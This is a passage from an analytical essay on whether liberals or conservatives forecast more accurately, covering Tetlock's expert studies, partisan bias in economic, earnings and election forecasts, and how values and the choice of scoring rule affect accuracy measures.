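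If the predictions were correlated at 0.1, all 472 would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. In the same data, lawyers predicted worse than everyone else, and Donaldson and colleagues concluded that a good forecaster need only "avoid law school and buy into liberalism". Few readers would take the advice about law school seriously based on eight people with law degrees, and the advice about liberalism rests on the same 26 pundits. The team was reluctant to extend the advice about liberalism beyond the period studied, and suggested that conservatism might have done well between 2000 and 2007.

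### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a record that depends much less on any single election. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts made 82,361 predictions about political and economic trends over about twenty years. Tetlock asked the questions, so the experts could not choose only subjects that suited them, as a columnist can.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post summarizing Tetlock's research, reports that whether an expert was on the left or the right made no significant difference to accuracy. Moderates did somewhat better than extremists. Education, experience and access to classified information did not help, and the best-known experts did slightly worse than the rest.

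Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained events through one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and held them tentatively. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worse than random guessing. Extreme views hardly affected foxes' accuracy, but extremist hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones. Hedgehogs also did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because specialists have more material for defending a favourite theory.

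Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that hedgehogs include people of many ideologies, such as libertarians, socialists and environmental pessimists. Donaldson and colleagues had suggested that conservatives might predict worse because they are more often hedgehogs. If that tendency were strong, the conservatives Tetlock studied should have forecast noticeably worse than the liberals, but they did not. A difference too small to be significant may still exist, and professional experts may not resemble ordinary partisans. But of the records described here, Tetlock's is the best evidence against a large general advantage for either side.

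Foxes are not a political faction, and even their forecasts had limited accuracy. The best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the best statistical models explained 47%. Events that the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. For a voter, the main lesson is that an expert's habit of considering other explanations is better evidence of accuracy than the expert's party. Tetlock also tried adjusting the scores for experts' values and recorded the excuses they made when forecasts failed, but neither changes this lesson.

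### Economists and growth

Economists who forecast for a living have more reason than most partisans to care about being right. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) compares Republican and Democratic economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey from 1986 to 2023. Unlike most such surveys, this one publishes the forecasters' names.

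The researchers looked those names up in voter registration files, records of political donations, and lists of people who had held partisan jobs. In an earlier version, described in slides by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), donors counted as partisan if more than 80% of the money they gave went to one party. The team dropped people who had switched parties or whose records conflicted, leaving 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans out of 233 forecasters. In the later version, they classified 122 of more than 300 forecasters, according to an article by Lakdawala. Most of the economists therefore remain unclassified, though in the earlier version their growth forecasts looked broadly similar to those of the classified economists.

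The slides give average forecasts of annualised economic growth two quarters ahead, and the average size of the errors, in percentage points.

| | Democratic economists | Republican economists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast, Democratic president | 2.60 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| Growth forecast, Republican president | 2.68 | 3.11 | 0.44 |
| Error, Democratic president | 1.42 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| Error, Republican president | 2.80 | 3.16 | 0.35 |

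The two groups predicted almost the same growth under Democratic presidents, but Republicans predicted considerably more than Democrats under Republican presidents. The final estimate of this gap is 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 10–15% of average growth. The gap does not depend on any one president. In the 2023 version, leaving out each president in turn gave estimates between 0.37 and 0.50. In an even earlier draft, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues looked at the months around two elections. Democrats became more optimistic relative to Republicans when Obama won in 2008, and the reverse happened when Trump won in 2016.

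The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Kay and colleagues conclude that Republicans forecast less accurately under Republican presidents, and attribute this to partisan optimism. In the 2023 slides, a simple comparison of the errors in the table could not rule out chance, but a stricter one could. The stricter comparison measured each economist against their own record and against others forecasting in the same month. This is preferable because economists joined and left the survey at different times, and someone who answered only in calm years will look more accurate than someone who forecast during a crash. The stricter comparison estimated the partisan effect at about 0.17 points. When the researchers averaged each party's forecasts, the Democratic average was more accurate under presidents of both parties, by 0.06 points under Democrats and 0.20 under Republicans.

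A rough calculation suggests that these errors depended heavily on whether growth came in above or below expectations. If actual growth follows a bell curve centered on a good forecast, with a standard deviation of 3 points, adding 0.4 points of optimism raises the average error by only about 0.02 points, because the optimism reduces the error almost as often as it increases it. The gaps in the slides are several times larger. They make sense if growth under Republican presidents usually fell short even of what Democrats expected, because the more optimistic side would then have the larger error almost every time.

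All four American recessions in the period began under Republican presidents. Kay and colleagues checked that recessions did not produce the gap in forecasts, but they did not check this for the gap in accuracy. The Republican economists may have overestimated what their party's policies would achieve, or they may have been optimistic at unlucky moments, such as shortly before a pandemic. The period covers too few presidencies to tell which explanation is right.

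### Why growth and not unemployment

The same economists' forecasts of unemployment and interest rates did not differ by party, and Kay and colleagues found no significant gap for inflation either. The inflation result is less precise, so a modest gap is still possible. According to the slides, Republicans predicted higher inflation than Democrats as prices rose under Joe Biden.

To explain why growth is different, Kay and colleagues use a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with prior beliefs. In the standard version of this calculation, the weight on the prior belief is

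w = (noise in the data)² ÷ [(noise in the data)² + (uncertainty of the prior)²]

with both quantities measured as standard deviations. Suppose one economist starts out expecting growth of 3.5% and another 2.5%, each with an uncertainty of 1 point, and both then see the same data. If the noise in the data is 0.8 points, w is 0.39, so the economists still differ by 0.39 points. If they began equally far apart on unemployment, but the noise was only 0.2 points, they would end up 0.04 apart. Economists find growth much harder to forecast than unemployment, so their politics has more room to affect the result.

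Noise alone can't explain why the gap closes when a Democrat takes office, because the data are noisy then too. Kay and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from beliefs about tax cuts. Republican forecasters grew more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news, as measured by Google searches. In Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), Lakdawala says the evidence suggests that Republican economists genuinely believe tax cuts do more for growth. If so, the gap reflects a real difference between two world-models of what causes growth, and it should appear mainly when a government is likely to cut taxes. The slides' other explanation, that economists think politics affects growth more than it affects inflation, may also be partly right.

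Public forecasts are not always sincere, however. *Wall Street Journal* forecasters take part for prestige and publicity, which they can gain from a distinctive forecast as well as an accurate one. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* examines whether professional forecasters slanted their predictions to influence Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It models a forecaster who must choose between lying to sway the vote and keeping a reputation for honesty. The American evidence on tax cuts seems to fit sincere belief better, but it does not rule out that forecasters wanted to promote the policy.

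### Company earnings

*CEO Political Ideology and Voluntary Forward-Looking Disclosure* (Elnahas, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that Republican chief executives in America made more accurate earnings forecasts, by 8.7% on average. The study covered forecasts published between 1993 and 2016 and used political donations to identify the executives' party. Republicans also forecast more often and further ahead, and were more likely to give a range rather than a single figure.

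Elnahas and colleagues attribute this to caution. A chief executive who misses a forecast may face lawsuits or lose the job, and the researchers expected conservatives to be more anxious to avoid either. Consistent with this, conservatives' accuracy advantage was 20.6% at firms with a high risk of litigation and 5.4% at firms with a low risk. In an earlier version of the paper, *CEO political ideology and management earnings forecast*, Hossain, Elnahas and Gao (2020) also found Republicans 14.3% less likely to publish over-optimistic forecasts.

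Neither result is strong evidence about political world-models. Chief executives choose whether to forecast, know far more about their companies than outsiders do, and can influence the earnings they predict. In *Politically conservative CEOs think differently about transparency*, Gao told George Mason University that he was using party as a stand-in for a cautious temperament and did not want to criticise either side.

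The choice of years may also have helped Republicans. Stuart, Wang and Willis (2025), in *CEO partisan bias and management earnings forecast bias*, found that chief executives published more optimistic forecasts when their own party held the presidency, though more able executives were less prone to this bias. The study covered forecasts from 2005 to 2018, according to Smith School of Business' *Why Partisan CEOs Wear Rose-Coloured Glasses*. A Democrat was president for 16 of the 24 years that Elnahas and colleagues examined, so Republican executives had half as many years as Democrats in which this bias could inflate their forecasts. This could explain part of the Republicans' lead, but it doesn't obviously explain why the lead was larger where lawsuits were more likely.

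Results for stock analysts, who forecast earnings from outside the company, are similarly mixed. *Political Contributions and Analyst Behavior* (Jiang, Kumar and Law, 2016) found that analysts who gave money only to Republicans revised their forecasts more cautiously and produced higher-quality research. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (Duchin and Lee, 2026) compared analysts covering the same firm at the same time. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive made earnings forecasts that were 9–10% lower and had 12–15% larger errors. The same analyst was also more pessimistic about firms run by members of the other party than about firms run by members of their own.

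Because that last comparison holds the analyst constant, it rules out a simple difference in skill or temperament. The analysts did not need to know the executive's party. Duchin and Lee examined transcripts of earnings calls and found that analysts who disagreed politically with the executive reacted more strongly to bad news about the firm and less strongly to bad news about the wider economy.

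### An error that both sides might share

Comparing factions can only detect errors that one side makes more than the other. It might miss errors like those made by economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. *Inflated Expectations* (Gandrud and Grafström, 2015) compared the staff's internal inflation forecasts from the 1970s to 2007 with actual inflation. The forecasts were about 13% too high under Democratic presidents and 11% too low under Republican ones.

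Gandrud and Grafström think the staff relied on a stereotype that Democrats tolerate inflation to protect jobs and Republicans do the opposite. They found this a better explanation than party loyalty, partly because the errors appeared throughout presidential terms and not only before elections. They also allowed for changes in economic conditions and monetary policy. Still, the period covers only a few presidents, so a few runs of unexpected inflation could have strongly affected the results.

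If Democratic and Republican economists share a mistaken stereotype, their inflation forecasts will agree but be wrong. A study like Kay and colleagues' would then find no partisan gap, so the absence of a gap is not evidence of accuracy.

### Wishful thinking about elections

Ordinary partisans disagree most clearly about who will win elections. The University of Texas at Austin's *Republicans and Democrats Expect Their Candidate to Win* (2020) reported that 87% of Democrats expected Biden to win and 84% of Republicans expected Trump to. Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024) reported that 90% of Democrats expected Kamala Harris to win and 87% of Republicans expected Trump to. Either survey alone would make one party look far better at forecasting (Democrats in 2020, Republicans in 2024), but across both elections members of each party were right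 about half the time.

Asking for probabilities makes the forecasts look less extreme but doesn't solve the problem. In Polarization Research Lab's *Path to 2024* (2024), the median Democrat gave Harris a 65% chance and the median Republican gave Trump 70%. Because Trump won, the Brier penalty was 0.42 for the Democratic forecast and 0.09 for the Republican one. If Harris had won, the penalties would have been 0.12 and 0.49. The median Democrat also gave Trump a 46% chance, so some respondents must have given the two candidates chances that added up to more than 100%. Scoring Democrats on their forecast for Trump instead would have reduced their penalty to 0.29.

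*Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the last month of the campaign and found that which candidate they preferred shaped who they later expected to win, but not the reverse. Dislike of the other side also seems to matter. *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times* links partisan hostility to the share of voters who expect their candidate to win, which has risen sharply over two decades to about nine in ten. Hope may also be necessary, since *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future* (Barnfield and Johns, 2025) found partisan bias in election expectations only among more hopeful people.

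People's tendency to predict a win for their preferred candidate is hard to change. Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026), in *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, asked some participants to take another person's perspective before predicting the result. These participants still predicted a win for their own candidate as strongly as the other participants did.

Opposite errors can cancel out, however. In the Bright Line Watch survey, 52% of all respondents expected Harris to win and 48% expected Trump to, close to professional forecasts at the time. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* describes a comparison across the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012, in which the public's combined expectations predicted winners and vote shares better than polls, betting markets, statistical models or experts. Two biased factions together can therefore forecast fairly well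 if their biases are about equal and neither faction is much larger.

Some people may have answered those surveys to show support for their side, and people who bet money on an election have a stronger reason to be careful. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines trading on the 2024 elections, with 395 markets classified by the party they favoured. The researchers could not see how traders voted, so they used the vote in each trader's home area. If people were betting on what they wanted, traders from Republican areas should have bought mostly Republican contracts and made more money when Republicans won. Local politics affected which party traders bet on far less than that. However, traders may not vote like their neighbours, which would hide some of the partisanship in their bets.

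Betting money does not remove every bias from forecasts. After the 2020 election, prices on the betting site PredictIt still gave Trump some chance of winning. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that the prices did not fit a reasonable allowance for his legal challenges. Traders making that allowance should have bet on a narrow Trump victory, the most likely result of a successful challenge. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) also urges caution about market prices, citing a study of more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Partisans may have helped to set market prices, so the prices may not be a neutral standard for judging partisans.

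### Where the tilt appears

Neither side forecasts better consistently across subjects. Studies more consistently find that people expect better outcomes when their own side is in power, or expect their own side to win. This bias can raise or lower their accuracy depending on whether events go their way, so which side appears more accurate often depends on the years studied. The economists are a partial exception, because their forecasts diverged only under Republican presidents.

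The tilt also seems to shrink when people have good information of their own. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) uses surveys of American households covering 12 presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changed parties, Republicans' and Democrats' expectations for the national economy reversed, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs did not. People see their own pay every month but know the national economy mostly through reports, which leaves more room for prior beliefs. Kay and colleagues explain the difference between growth and unemployment forecasts in the same way.

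Good information does not always prevent partisan bias in forecasts. Voters in 2024 could read polls showing a very close race, yet 38% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats told Bright Line Watch that their candidate would win by "quite a bit". Chief executives have better information about their own companies than almost anyone, and they too grew more optimistic when their party held the White House.

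## Can accuracy be separated from values?

People who expect the same things should get the same accuracy score, even if they want different things. In practice, values can affect the score through how questions are worded, how serious people consider different mistakes, which scoring rule is chosen, and the loyalties that some answers express. Researchers have a partial remedy for each of these problems.

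### Words that describe and judge

A fall in unemployment from 5.0% to 4.8% could be described as "got better" or "stayed about the same". In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) gave American partisans these figures, along with a fall in inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%, and asked them to describe each change. Respondents were randomly assigned to read either that it was Barack Obama's last year in office or that Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Both descriptions referred to 2016.

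| Survey | Change described | "Got better" when the question mentioned their own side | "Got better" when it mentioned the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 2020 (1,425 partisans) | Unemployment | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| | Inflation | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| Lucid, 2023 (624 partisans) | Unemployment | 55.0% | 48.9% |
| | Inflation | 59.4% | 49.0% |

Chance could explain the gap on unemployment in the Lucid survey, but could not easily explain the other three. Everyone saw the same figures, so differences in memory can't explain the gaps. Respondents may have demanded a bigger improvement before giving the other party credit, or wanted to support their own. They may also have disbelieved the figures, with some justification, because official statistics show that inflation rose during 2016. Someone who knew the figures might also not consider lower inflation an improvement when the rate is already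 2%.

Asking for a number avoids most of this problem, because respondents can answer "By how many percentage points did unemployment change?" without applying their own standard of what counts as better. Roush and Sood did not test whether more precise options would reduce the effect, though in the survey questions they had collected earlier, partisan gaps were wider where the options were vague.

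"Better" is easy to replace with a number, but "exploited", a word in one of Buturovic and Klein's disputed statements, is not. Philosophers call words like "exploited" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams's examples in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) include treachery, brutality and courage. Facts limit how people can use these words, since a man can't commit treachery against someone who never trusted him. But calling an act treacherous also gives a reason not to do it.

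A researcher might try to split "exploited" into a factual part, such as "paid less than half of what their work earns the company", and a separate expression of disapproval. Williams doubted this would work in general. He thought someone with no grasp of why people care about treachery could not predict which new cases they would call treacherous. Hilary Putnam made a related argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). When a historian explains a rebellion by saying that the king was cruel, the description may be true, but it also condemns the king. Other philosophers think the split is possible, and that the factual part is merely vague or has no convenient name.

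Researchers can compare factions without resolving this dispute by leaving out the word "exploited" and asking what the workers earn, what the company makes from their work, and what other jobs are available. The answers can be scored clearly. But two people could get every answer right and still disagree about exploitation, and if Williams was right, these questions may not test some of what people understand about social life.

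### The cost of being wrong

Maya and Tom both think there is a 30% chance of a financial crisis. Maya warns the public and Tom does not. They may disagree only about whether a false alarm would be worse than failing to warn of a real crisis.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a crisis, and p the probability of a crisis. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and silence has an expected cost of pM. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

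p > F ÷ (F + M).

Maya thinks missing a crisis is three times as bad as a false alarm, so she warns whenever the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Tom thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he warns only above 50%.

In 100 such situations, about 30 will end in a crisis. Maya will raise 70 false alarms and Tom will miss 30 crises. If a researcher counts all mistakes equally, Tom looks more than twice as accurate. If the researcher counts each missed crisis three times, as Maya would, Tom's total rises to 90 and Maya looks better. Neither count measures the accuracy of their beliefs, which are identical.

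Published commentary often mixes judgments about how probable an event is with judgments about whether it is worth preparing for. A columnist who writes that a crisis is coming may mean that it is probable, or only that it is probable enough to prepare for. The students at Hamilton College who coded pundits' wording as numbers could not easily distinguish the two. A faction that especially dreads some danger may warn of it at a lower probability than its opponents would, and so may look inaccurate on that subject even if both sides consider the danger equally probable.

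Asking for probabilities fixes this, as long as people state the ones they believe. Even then, a warning can change events. If the government listens to Maya and prevents the crisis, her 30% will look too high. She could instead forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast if the government acts.

### The right mistake

The experts in Tetlock's twenty-year study gave probabilities, but some still appealed to the costs of error when their forecasts failed. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they tended to say they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tested this defence by rescoring the forecasts in ways that would help the hedgehogs, the experts who explained events through one big idea. None of his adjustments closed the gap in accuracy between them and the foxes, who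 drew on many ideas. Different views about the costs of error therefore don't seem to explain why hedgehogs forecast worse.

Adjusting scores for values is risky because it can reward experts for misstating their beliefs. Suppose two experts assess 100 countries at risk of a coup, and coups happen in 20 of them. One expert gives every country a 20% chance, and the other gives every country 40%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the accurate expert scores 0.16 and the alarmist 0.20. If a researcher considers missing a coup the worse error and triples the penalty whenever a coup happens, the accurate expert scores 0.416 and the alarmist does better, with 0.344. The new rule is not "proper", because an expert who believed the chance was 20% would expect the best score from reporting about 43%.

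Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe a way to penalize some errors more than others without rewarding exaggeration. If missing an event is three times as bad as a false alarm, a forecaster gets a penalty of 0.75 for saying 25% or less when the event happens, 0.25 for saying more than 25% when it does not, and none otherwise. In the coup example, the accurate expert now gets 15 penalty points and the alarmist gets 20. This rule is proper, but it treats 26% and 99% as the same forecast. Merkle and Steyvers also give smoother versions that distinguish between them, but the closer these come to the original rule, the less they distinguish. One version close to the original gives practically the same score to someone who always says 50% and someone who always says 85%.

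If forecasters can announce their values after the event, adjusting for those values can excuse almost any error. Those who predicted a disaster that never came can say that complacency is dangerous, and those who missed one can say that panic is. Collins describes a similar inconsistency among experts, who often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, though almost none of them made that excuse for anyone else. Forecasters who want credit for treating some errors as worse than others should have to state beforehand how much worse they are, and apply the same weights to disasters that would embarrass their own side. Even then, nobody can check that the stated weights are sincere.

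### Leaving the values to someone else

Asking people for probabilities assumes they can estimate them without making value judgements of their own. Philosophers of science have argued about this at least since 1953, when Richard Rudner published *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be surer that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

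Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He added that there is no single measure of how serious a mistake would be, because the same hypothesis can matter to many different decisions. On this view, Maya and Tom should both publish their 30%. Governments will then prepare or wait depending on whether they fear crises or false alarms more.

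Rudner had already considered this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about that confidence.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that value judgements affect research long before anyone states a conclusion. In one of its examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks making a safe chemical look dangerous, and not counting them risks the opposite. The pathologists' choice affects any probability that scientists later calculate from the data.

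Researchers who compare factions also have to make choices that can depend on their values, such as whether to count a failed mutiny as a coup. They usually set statistical tests to guard more against reporting a partisan difference that doesn't exist than against missing a real one. A researcher who thought missing a real difference was worse might set a different standard.

Jeffrey's reply works best for forecasts on settled questions. If Maya's fear of crises has led her to say 30% when she should have said 10%, a long enough record of her forecasts will show it. Douglas's argument applies more to the data and definitions behind the score, which later events may never correct. Researchers can publish the doubtful cases and score them both ways, but this soon becomes unmanageable, since ten doubtful outcomes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

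### Whose decisions a score counts

Even when everyone states honest probabilities, someone has to choose the scoring rule. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A bold forecaster gave each of the ten a probability of 99.9%, and a cautious forecaster gave each 60%.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| Cautious forecaster | 0.180 | 0.551 |

Lower is better on both, so each forecaster wins under one rule.

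A theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989 explains why the rankings differ. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates it with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Compared with making the other choice, she is 2 units worse off if she takes it on a dry day and 3 units worse off if she leaves it at home on a wet day. She should therefore take it if the chance of rain is above 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. For this decision, a forecast of 45% is as good as one of 95%, because both lead her to take the umbrella.

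Alice will face other decisions with other thresholds, and she doesn't know yet which ones. She can still judge a forecast by the average loss it would cause her, giving more weight to thresholds that she expects to meet often or when the stakes are high. Schervish proved that any such set of weights produces a proper scoring rule, and that practically every proper scoring rule comes from some set of weights. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of

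1 ÷ [t(1 − t)],

so a decision that requires 99% confidence counts about 25 times as much as one that requires 50%.

In the ten-event example, someone who acts at any probability above 50% would act every time with either forecaster. The choice matters to people whose thresholds are between 60% and 99.9%. They would act ten times and raise one false alarm if they followed the bold forecaster, but would never act and would miss nine events if they followed the cautious one. The bold forecaster is therefore better for them unless a false alarm is more than nine times as bad as a miss, which means a threshold above 90%. The logarithmic score favours the cautious forecaster because it gives so much weight to people with thresholds that high, such as a president who would launch a pre-emptive strike only if 95% sure that an attack was coming.

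Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding whose decisions count, and no rule suits every purpose. Levinstein notes that the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a house fire matters a lot to someone buying insurance, whereas someone planning a picnic mostly needs to know whether rain is more likely than not. His version of Schervish's theorem also assumes that acting on a forecast doesn't change the event. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but acting on a political warning often affects the outcome. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends Schervish's result from probabilities to estimates of quantities, which would include estimates of the unemployment rate.

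Several early studies found that the popular scoring rules ranked forecasters in nearly the same order. Merkle and Steyvers found much less agreement when they compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster who often gave extreme probabilities came third on the Brier score and last on the logarithmic score. The choice of rule can therefore change rankings based on real forecasts, though ten people are too few to show how often this happens.

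Researchers can report the average loss at every threshold instead of relying on one scoring rule. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls a graph of these losses a Murphy diagram. If one faction's curve is lower at every threshold, that faction scores better under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the graph shows which faction's forecasts would serve which users better. Researchers who know what the forecasts are for can also build a rule that weights each threshold as they choose, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) suggests.

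### Better for everyone

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) gives a condition under which one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another, whatever the user values. The condition is that the first forecaster is "more refined" than the second, meaning that someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first's forecasts.

Suppose Nora gives half of all events a 90% chance and the other half 10%, while Paul gives half 70% and the other half 30%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Someone with only Nora's forecasts could imitate Paul's by tossing two coins for each event. When Nora says 90%, the imitator says 30% if both coins land heads and 70% otherwise. When Nora says 10%, the imitator says 70% if both land heads and 30% otherwise. Three-quarters of the imitator's 70% forecasts will come from Nora's 90% group and one-quarter from her 10%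 group, so 70% of them will come true, as with Paul's. Because adding coin tosses to a forecast can't make it more useful, nobody has a reason to prefer Paul's forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that a forecaster who is more refined in this sense scores better under every strictly proper scoring rule.

In many pairs of forecasters, neither meets the condition relative to the other. Suppose Rita forecasts 100 events. She gives ten of them a 100% chance and another ten a 0% chance, and is right about all twenty. She gives the other 80 a 50% chance, and half of them happen. Someone who thinks both kinds of error are equally bad will make 40 mistakes by following Rita and 30 by following Paul. Someone who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss will act only on forecasts above 80%. This person will act on the ten events Rita is certain will happen and miss 40 others, but will miss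 all 50 by following Paul, who never goes above 70%. Which forecaster is better therefore depends on the user's values, and the same could easily be true of two factions.

DeGroot and Fienberg also discuss sufficiency, a more general condition that doesn't require calibration. Broecker (2011), in *Forecast sufficiency and scoring rules*, calls it the most general way yet found to define "more informative". But a badly calibrated forecaster who meets the condition is better for everyone only if users know how to correct the forecasts. For example, the bold forecaster gave all ten events a probability of 99.9%, and the cautious one gave them all 60%. A reader who knew their records would take both figures to mean 90%, and would have no reason to prefer either forecaster.

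### Answers that show who people are

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied public disputes about science, argued in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015) that some survey questions measure which group people belong to more than what they know. One of his examples is the statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, which surveys had long used to test scientific knowledge. Among very religious Americans, those who know more science in general are no more likely to say the statement is true.

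In a 2012 survey reported by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, about half of Americans said it was true that humans developed from earlier species of animals. When the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", about seven in ten said it was true. Many people evidently know what the theory says but do not accept it.

Kahan found a similar pattern on climate change. Liberals and conservatives with more scientific knowledge disagreed more about whether humans are warming the planet. But when he asked what climate scientists believe, those with more scientific knowledge answered more accurately in both groups. He argued that one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with their group can lose them friends, so people have good reason to answer as their group does. Kahan didn't think they were lying. He described a farmer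 who rejects climate change as a member of his community but relies on it when he plans his crops.

This is a strong argument against using such questions to measure general scientific knowledge, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a comparison of world-models. People who sincerely believe that humans are not warming the planet are wrong, even if they believe it out of loyalty. Asking what scientists think measures a different belief, since someone can answer perfectly while thinking the scientists are mistaken. It is therefore better to ask both questions and report the answers separately. Researchers could also offer money for accurate forecasts of global temperature, which would give people a reason to set loyalty aside, but someone could predict warming correctly and still be wrong about its cause.

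### Fixing the facts

Psychologists can also give everyone the same facts and study the disagreement that remains. Tetlock and the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell first did this in 1993, using invented societies. *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations* (Mitchell and Tetlock, 2009) describes the method. Real disputes about welfare mix values with beliefs about why people are poor, and people may adjust those beliefs to avoid an uncomfortable choice. In an invented society, the experimenter decides why people are poor.

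Participants read about three societies, in which the correlation between effort and income was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. They then compared pairs of income distributions within a society, some more equal and some with a higher average income, and chose the fairer of each pair. They judged as outsiders, with nothing to gain personally. "Fair" is a thick concept, but in this experiment the researchers wanted to measure the evaluation.

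Liberals and conservatives in these studies often agreed. When income closely followed effort, both groups accepted considerable inequality as long as nobody fell below the poverty line. When income depended little on effort, most people in both groups wanted to make the poorest as well off as possible. They disagreed most about the society where income depended moderately on effort, with liberals leaning towards equality and conservatives towards a higher average income. Participants consistently said this society was most like the United States.

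Mitchell and Tetlock suggest that disagreements about social justice may come from different beliefs about how society rewards people as often as from different values. The experiment shows only that people on both sides would judge differently if they believed different facts, and it did not measure what they believed about America. Since everyone had the same facts about the middle society, their disagreement about it probably partly reflects values.

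In a later experiment, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues presented some of the same distributions as the result of taking income from one group and giving it to another. Both liberals and conservatives thought these distributions less fair than identical ones that a society had started with, at least where income depended moderately or strongly on effort. A survey that compared only views on taxes would miss that distinction. What people consider fair can also differ from what they want for themselves. When Ordóñez and Mellers used the same method, most participants rated societies that rewarded effort as fair, but said they would rather live in those with a high minimum income.

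Skeptics could object that people report only the motives they are aware of and not ashamed of. Conservatives might talk about effort when they really want to defend the existing order. Mitchell and Tetlock answer that even many committed conservatives favoured equality when luck determined people's incomes, and that many committed liberals favoured a higher average income when hard work alone determined them. People who were merely defending or attacking inequality would have had no reason to change their answers.

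It is less certain that participants set aside what they already believed about the world. In a related study by Michelbach and colleagues, how far the invented society rewarded merit affected white participants' willingness to accept inequality, but not that of participants from racial minorities. Mitchell and Tetlock suspect that people with different experiences of how America rewards merit find it hard to forget them, even when judging an imaginary country. More realistic scenarios could make this worse, because people find it harder to accept invented facts about a situation they recognise.

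## Does a good record on settled questions carry over to unsettled ones?

In the early 1980s, many American liberals thought Ronald Reagan was dangerously reckless towards the Soviet Union, and many conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began to reform it, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalled watching political advisers on both sides explain away their wrong predictions. Conservatives could say that Reagan's pressure had forced the reforms, and liberals could say that a failing economy would have forced them under any president. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", because whatever happened, people drew the lesson they already believed.

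Many of the questions that most divide political factions remain unsettled because they concern what a policy caused, what would have happened without it, or what the world will be like in fifty years. For example, nobody can rerun the 1980s with a different president to see what Reagan's policy achieved. Factions can be scored on settled questions, but those scores are useful for judging their answers to unsettled ones only if accuracy carries over.

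### Explaining failures away

Tetlock heard the same kind of explanation from experts on the Iraq War. They said that events had almost gone their way, that they would be proved right later, or that they had made the right mistake. His book *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven such defences. The other four are that the conditions attached to the forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that something improbable had simply happened, and that politics is too chaotic to predict.

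Experts who blame a failed forecast on bad luck or timing can be right. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance has little reason to change their mind when it happens once. But if they gave ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and four of them happened, bad luck is a poor explanation, because four or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were right. Similarly, being wrong "only about the timing" is a weak defence unless the expert names a new date.

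### Which belief failed?

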